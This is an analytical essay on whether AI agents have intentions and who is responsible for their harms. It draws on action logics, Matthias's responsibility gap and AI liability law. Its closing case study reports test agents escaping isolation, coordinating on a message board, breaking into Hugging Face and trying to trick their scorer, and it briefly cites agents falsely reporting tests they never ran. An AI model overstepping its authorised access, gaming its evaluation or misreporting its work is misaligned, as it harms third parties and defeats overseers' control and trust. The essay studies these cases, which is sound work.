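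Bratman's three roles for an intention offer a more specific test. An agent that makes a task list and works through it treats its goal as a problem to solve, and may reject steps that conflict with that goal. Agents that report passing tests they never ran fit the third role, keeping track of success, less well. But poor follow-through does not show that an agent had no intention, since people also have intentions they do not act on. Shin cites psychological research in which people failed to act on roughly 47 per cent of their intentions.

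**Behaviour under intervention.** Ward and colleagues use the behavioural test of intention described earlier, which avoids the search for internal states. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, they object that logics of belief, desire and intention are unsuitable for assessing trained models, because these logics usually take intention as primitive and do not combine easily with statistical learning. With a testable definition, researchers no longer have to write that a system acts "as if" it had an aim.

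The test could be applied to false reports. Suppose an agent falsely claims to have completed a review. To find out whether it does so to make the user believe the review is complete, a researcher would guarantee that the user will believe this whatever the agent writes. If the agent then admits the review is incomplete, it had intended to produce that belief. If it still makes the false claim, the user's belief was not a sufficient reason for it. Smyth and colleagues did not run such an experiment, but they suggest two explanations that do not require an aim to deceive. Training may reward the appearance of finished work, or finished work and claims of it may always have gone together in training, so that the model learned to pursue the claim.

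The thermostat passes this test too, but Ward and colleagues partly answer this objection by limiting their claim. They define only the intention with which an agent acts, which they distinguish from intentional action, intentions for the future and intentional mental states. So even if Velasquez is right that A has no mind, A could still pass the test. A positive result would identify what the deletion was for, which may be all an engineer needs to know.

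**Agency without intention.** Luciano Floridi separates agency from intention. On what he calls the standard view, agency requires mental states that cause intentional action. He instead places agency on a spectrum that begins with interactivity and continues to autonomy and adaptability. On this view, an investigator could record that A deleted the live copy, and compare A with other systems, without first settling whether A has mental states. The studies of false claims already take this approach by comparing messages with logs and databases.

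The obvious objection is that the spectrum has no natural starting point. Defenders of the standard view will say that Floridi has described behaviour and renamed it. Spiegel accepts that the boundary is fluid but thinks the spectrum still marks a difference, because learning systems work more independently of their programmers than a coffee machine does. She also reports Daniel Dennett's intermediate position. He calls anything to which we can ascribe purposes an intentional system, and holds that every moral agent must be an intentional system but not every intentional system is a moral agent. On this view, AI systems could have a status similar to that of infants and complex animals.

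### Moral and legal agency

The typology of agency for advanced AI systems instead addresses what type of agency a system might have. It classifies agency as moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human, which gives eight combinations. An adult person is an individual, human agent in both the moral and the legal sense. A corporation is conventionally considered a collective, non-human legal agent, but whether corporations are also moral agents is contested.

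An AI system would be an individual, non-human agent, and the typology lists both the moral and the legal agency of such agents as controversial. Moral agency depends on an agent's inner motivation, above all its intentions, and according to the typology, it is unlikely that any current AI system qualifies. Legal agency, which a newborn child lacks, does not depend on acting intentionally, so an AI system could have it without first being shown to have a mind.

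This separation works well for liability that depends only on what happened, but less well for crimes that require purpose or knowledge. A legal system that recognised A as an agent would still have to choose one of the four answers about intention before it could convict A of destroying the data on purpose.

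## Who is responsible for what an artificial agent does

Whether or not a court could convict A, the owner of the lost data will look for a person or company to answer for the loss. At noon on the day of the loss, D, the company that runs A, gave A permission to delete files, without knowing that A would use it at midnight. B can answer for the backup, but nobody seems able to answer for the deletion. A responsibility gap exists when neither a person nor a machine is responsible for a harm. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that machines that learn make such gaps unavoidable.

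### Matthias's argument

The argument has five premises:

1. People are responsible for a result only if they had control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose freely among suitable alternatives.
2. With ordinary machines, somebody has this control. The operator answers for a machine that works as its manual describes, and the manufacturer answers for one that does not.
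3. A machine that learns while it operates changes the rules by which it acts, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict or control what it does in a particular case.
4. People often cannot supervise such a machine, because it works too fast, has information they lack or would cost too much to watch.
5. Society cannot do without these machines.

Matthias concludes that for a growing number of machine actions nobody has enough control to be responsible, and that blaming people for them would be unjust. In one of his examples, the elevators in an office tower learn from traffic patterns. One of them leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually reach a minimum, but could not have predicted or prevented this wait.

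Harm that nobody is responsible for is not new. A technician might steer a vehicle on Mars by radio, with a 20-minute delay and poor visibility. If the vehicle falls into a hole, Matthias thinks nobody is responsible and society should share the cost. In a second version, the vehicle steers itself using what it has learned about the terrain and again falls into a hole, this time because of a decision, though not one made by a person.

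The premise about control fits an action's author. Matthias says that holding people responsible means expecting them to explain their intentions and beliefs, or regarding them as proper objects of attitudes such as resentment and gratitude. The elevator's manufacturer has no intention to explain, since it never chose to keep the executive waiting. Passive responsibility does not require such a choice. At noon, the formula φ ∧ ◇[D]¬φ is true of the loss on h₄, because the data will be lost and D could have ensured its safety by withholding permission to delete. The formula is true whether or not D predicted what A would do. If D knew that A might delete the data while the backup was off, D's passive responsibility is informational as well as causal.

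The premise about ordinary machines does not depend on intention, but it relies too heavily on the manual. Matthias thinks a manual gives the operator control by stating what the machine will do. The user is responsible if a candle burns down a house, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. A manual can also state what a machine might do. If A's manual warns that A may delete any file it can reach, D accepts that risk by giving A access, even though the warning does not predict which files A will delete. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the elevator's manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without proper warning. He calls this "a different point", but selling them without that warning is a human choice for which someone can be held responsible.

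The premise about learning is often true, but it shows only that people cannot predict particular actions. Matthias considers the reply that they can still predict how often things will go wrong. He rejects it because a statistic, such as 97 per cent of elevators working almost perfectly, does not guarantee that a given elevator will work without error. But people can be to blame for taking a risk even if they were not certain of the result. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame, for instance, requires only probabilities.

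Statistics help less with a new kind of harm. Matthias imagines a robot dog that learns to save battery power by galloping, and then runs into a child. If nobody could have foreseen that it would gallop, its manufacturer is at most causally responsible. This is the strongest case for a responsibility gap, although the case weakens once the manufacturer knows about the first accident.

People can also control a machine without supervising it. Matthias describes a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist, where requiring an expert to check every result would defeat the purpose. But D could have restricted A without anyone watching it at midnight, either by letting it archive files but not delete them, or by blocking deletion while the backup was off. If supervision was possible but too expensive, somebody decided not to pay for it.

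Passive responsibility requires an alternative, so the only premise that could directly defeat it is the claim that society cannot do without learning machines. But that claim is about whole fields, such as traffic control and medical diagnosis. Even if hospitals need software that learns, that does not mean D had to let A delete the only live copy of someone's data.

These replies leave part of the gap open. A person who destroyed the data on purpose would have the highest grade of responsibility, but here no human has it. Someone who thinks that justice requires a culprit will not be satisfied with a company that could have withheld a permission. Passive causal responsibility is also very common. The electricity company could have prevented the loss by cutting off the power, and it differs from D in a judgement of blame only because it had no duty to do so.

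### Acting through another

D might object that A, not D, deleted the copy. This defence conflicts with an old legal maxim, *qui facit per alium facit per se*, which means roughly that whoever acts through another acts in person.

The logic of bringing-it-about can express the situation the maxim describes. Write Biat(D, φ) for "D brings it about that φ". Suppose D did more than give permission and configured A to delete files whenever the disk was full. Then this formula may be true:

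Biat(D, Biat(A, erased))

Since whatever an agent brings about is true, it follows that A erased the copy. Whether D also erased it is a matter of dispute. Herzig and colleagues report several positions:

| Position | What the formula implies about D |
|---|---|
| The maxim holds | D erases the copy |
| Elgesem rejects the maxim | it does not follow that D erases the copy |
| Troquard's compromise | D and A, as a group, erase the copy |
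| Santos and others distinguish direct from indirect agency | D erases the copy indirectly but not directly |

The distinction between direct and indirect agency seems most useful to an investigator. An investigator who used only the maxim would describe D the same way whether D configured A or typed the command itself, and one who used Elgesem's view would leave out D's connection with the erasure. None of these positions applies if D only gave permission, because D would not have brought it about that A deleted anything.

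In stit logic, one agent can hardly act through another at all. Herzig and colleagues call the relevant principle "make do implies settled":

[D][A]φ → □φ

It follows from the independence of agents:

1. Suppose D sees to it that A sees to it that φ. Then A's choice guarantees φ on every history that D's choice leaves open.
2. Pick any history through the moment. By independence, A's choice on that history has at least one history in common with D's choice.
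3. On the history they have in common, A's choice guarantees φ.
4. So φ is true on every history in that choice of A's, including the one we picked.
5. Since we could have picked any history, φ is true on all of them and was already settled.

With the deliberative stit, the nested formula "D sees to it that A sees to φ" is never true when D and A are different agents. D could make A see to φ only if φ were settled, and in that case A could not see to φ in the deliberative sense.

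This result holds even though D acts at noon and independence concerns choices that agents make at the same moment. No agent can choose between histories that have not yet divided, so D's choice at noon contains either all the histories that pass through m or none of them. If that choice ensures that A will see to the erasure at m, the copy is erased on every history through m, and A has no alternative at midnight.

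Stit logic therefore allows two descriptions of D's role. If A could still have archived the data at midnight, D gave A the opportunity to delete the data but did not make A do so. If D's configuration had already settled the erasure, A was like a timer, and D saw to the erasure at noon. D bears some responsibility in both cases, because D could have withheld the permission. But people often get others to act by ordering, paying or persuading them while leaving them free to refuse, and stit logic cannot describe this as making someone act.

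### Delegating a task

In *A Logic of Delegation*, Norman and Reed (2009) accept the maxim and build a logic around it. Their operator S means that an agent is responsible for achieving a state of affairs, and T means that an agent is responsible for carrying out an action. Neither operator specifies what the responsible agent does, so an agent can be responsible for a deletion by ordering another to carry it out.

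Two of their principles, in a notation adapted to the example, are:

- S(D, S(A, φ)) → S(A, φ)
- S(D, S(A, φ)) → S(D, φ)

If agent D is responsible for agent A's being responsible for φ, then both are responsible for φ, so D remains responsible after delegating. The same holds for actions: if D is responsible for A's being responsible for a deletion, D is also responsible for the deletion. Norman and Reed note that stit theorists such as Belnap and Perloff cannot accept these principles, because independence makes the nested formulas false.

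People usually delegate tasks that lie in the future, so the logic also includes tenses. With F for "at some point in a possible future", one principle is:

S(D, F S(A, φ)) → S(D, Fφ)

If D arranges at noon for A to be responsible for freeing the space at midnight, D is already responsible at noon for the space being free later.

The logic deals less well with tasks that go wrong. Its axiom S(A, φ) → φ makes an agent responsible only for what comes about. If A accepts the task and then waits all night, S(A, free) is false, although D would naturally complain that freeing the space was A's responsibility, in the sense of a duty.

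D delegated freeing the space, not destroying the data, so the loss of the data raises a separate problem. The principles make D responsible for the loss only if D was responsible for A being responsible for it, which is the point in dispute. Passive responsibility is more useful here because it also covers results that nobody delegated.

### Law without a guilty machine

Many legal rules depend on intention, which creates a problem if the agent that caused the harm has none. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin worry that a company could avoid liability by using a program instead of employing a person. They propose that courts apply objective standards, either by asking whether the conduct met a standard of reasonable care or by presuming that an actor intends the foreseeable consequences of its actions. The people and companies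 that design and use the program would be liable, and nobody could lower their duty of care by replacing a human agent with an artificial one.

Under this proposal, the owner could sue D without proving that A has a mind. A court could ask whether a careful administrator would have risked a one-in-ten chance of destroying the data to save a cost of 2. It would still need a standard for acceptable risk, as it does for recklessness. Presuming intention from foreseeable consequences would also remove the distinction between side effects and aims, which matters little for compensation but a great deal for crimes that require purpose.

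California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, deals with a narrower question. Under it, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm cannot plead that the system did so autonomously. They can still contest causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else was at fault. D could not defend itself by saying that A acted on its own, but it could argue that nobody could have foreseen the loss or that B was partly to blame. The statute stops defendants from using the gap as a defence, but it does not make them liable for everything their systems do.

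The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products without requiring the injured person to prove fault. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product. In deciding whether a product is defective, courts must consider its ability to keep learning after release, which is the feature on which Matthias bases the responsibility gap. The directive covers the destruction of data, but not of data used for professional purposes, so a business that lost its records could not claim under it.

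Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt the directive, and it will apply only to products that reach the market after that date. A manufacturer can generally still escape liability by showing that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. The maker of the galloping robot might qualify for this defence, so the directive does not close the gap completely.

### The attack on Hugging Face

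In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents' actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The test used ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well models can attack software through one specified weakness. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to find the limits of the models' abilities.

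OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI's technical report states that agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

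METR's findings, based on a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, are evidence that at least some agents acted knowingly in Broersen's terms. Agents often wrote that their actions were outside their task, and one stated, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR found no agent that concluded the attack was part of its assignment. Early accounts had suggested that the agents hardly knew what they were doing. In July, Fortune (2026) wrote that they might not even have considered it cheating, and quoted a Hugging Face employee as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

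### What the agents were after

The investigators describe the agents' purpose differently. OpenAI reports that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions to their tasks. METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it into passing them.

METR's main evidence is what the agents wrote in their reasoning. It examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and recorded every reason it found:

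| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to the scorer or information about it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever they might find | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main reason for roughly 60 per cent of these agents, and solutions or records were the main reason for roughly 30 per cent. METR warns that the two reasons were often hard to tell apart and that it had no time to check the classifications carefully. It also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, for its analysis, and found that this model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about.

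Other facts support METR's account. Many agents were confident that their tasks were impossible, so they had little reason to expect a valid solution on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. So agents looked for another route mostly when they could not succeed in the intended way.

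This comparison resembles the behavioural test of intention, in which an investigator checks whether an agent still acts once something else guarantees the result. But it was not an experiment, and agents with harder tasks also had more time to find the message board because they worked for longer. A more direct test would be to give the agents full information about the scorer and check whether they still attacked Hugging Face. METR could not run this test on the model behind about 95 per cent of the agents involved, because OpenAI had withdrawn it from research use after the incident.

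The agents also had aims beyond their own scores. Some risked failing their tasks to obtain information for others, and one reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." A causal model that gave each agent utility only for its own score would leave out this motive. Whether any of these aims were intentions in the full sense depends on what an intention requires.

Fortune also reported OpenAI's statement that the models had no malicious intent. This may be true, since none of the reasons METR found suggests that the agents wanted to harm Hugging Face. But they broke in to get information, and if they had already had it, they would not have had that reason to break in. On the causal definitions, they therefore intended to gain access, and any harm to the company was a side effect.

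### Who could have prevented it

At least one agent refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. These models could therefore refuse, at least in the sense of ability that repeated runs can reveal. But the attack went ahead without that agent, and with about 700 others involved, a single refusal was unlikely to stop it. An agent could also have warned a person, but METR found between three and six that considered doing so and none that did.

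OpenAI had several chances to intervene, according to OpenAI's own technical report:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training start leaving messages for one another through a shared service, and an internal team notices messages and unauthorised internet access |
| 27 June | Responders trace a security alert to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
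| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken administrator control of the service, and OpenAI takes it offline |
| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume after OpenAI has made changes to the service |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and stops the evaluation |

OpenAI is at least passively responsible in the causal sense, because it could have prevented the attack by not resuming the evaluations. Whether it is also informationally responsible depends on how we describe the outcome. By 7 July its responders knew that agents had taken over a system they were only supposed to use. But OpenAI had blocked the weaknesses it had found, and the agents then exploited a previously unknown one. The company therefore had good reason to think that agents might break out of a test again, but not necessarily that they would attack Hugging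 Face.

The knowledge was also spread across the company. An internal team had noticed the messages in May, but OpenAI says the messages' significance was not apparent in early July to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. If we treat the company as a single agent, it may have known more than anyone who could have kept the evaluations switched off.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI says that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. In saying this, it does not admit negligence, which depends on what it should have known at the time. However, the alerts of June and early July came before OpenAI resumed the evaluations, so recognising their importance did not require hindsight about the attack.

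If OpenAI's own findings are right, it could also have made the tests much safer without stopping them. In preliminary experiments after the incident, the company found that the instructions and software it uses in its coding product could cut attacks on outside infrastructure to less than one per cent of the previous rate. It also found that an automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. However, such precautions might have made it harder to measure what the models could do.

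Matthias's premise about prediction fits this case well, since nobody at OpenAI seems to have foreseen the agents' particular moves. His account of how people lose control fits less well, because he emphasises machines that learn new behaviour from their surroundings after release. OpenAI found that its own training had sometimes rewarded cheating and unauthorised tool use, and that such behaviour had become more common as training went on. Reviewing millions of attempts at tasks is difficult, but the company chose the tasks and the rewards.

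Others could also have prevented parts of the attack. Some Hugging Face users had left credentials exposed on the internet, and the benchmark's designers had unintentionally included impossible tasks. If a different choice by any of them would have prevented the attack, they are passively responsible in the causal sense, even though some were customers of the victim. But they did not know that OpenAI would run these agents, while OpenAI knew that agents had already escaped its controls. If Hugging Face sued under California law, AB 316 would prevent OpenAI from using the agents' autonomy as a defense. OpenAI could still argue that the attack was unforeseeable, and a court would then have to consider the warnings of May, June and early July.
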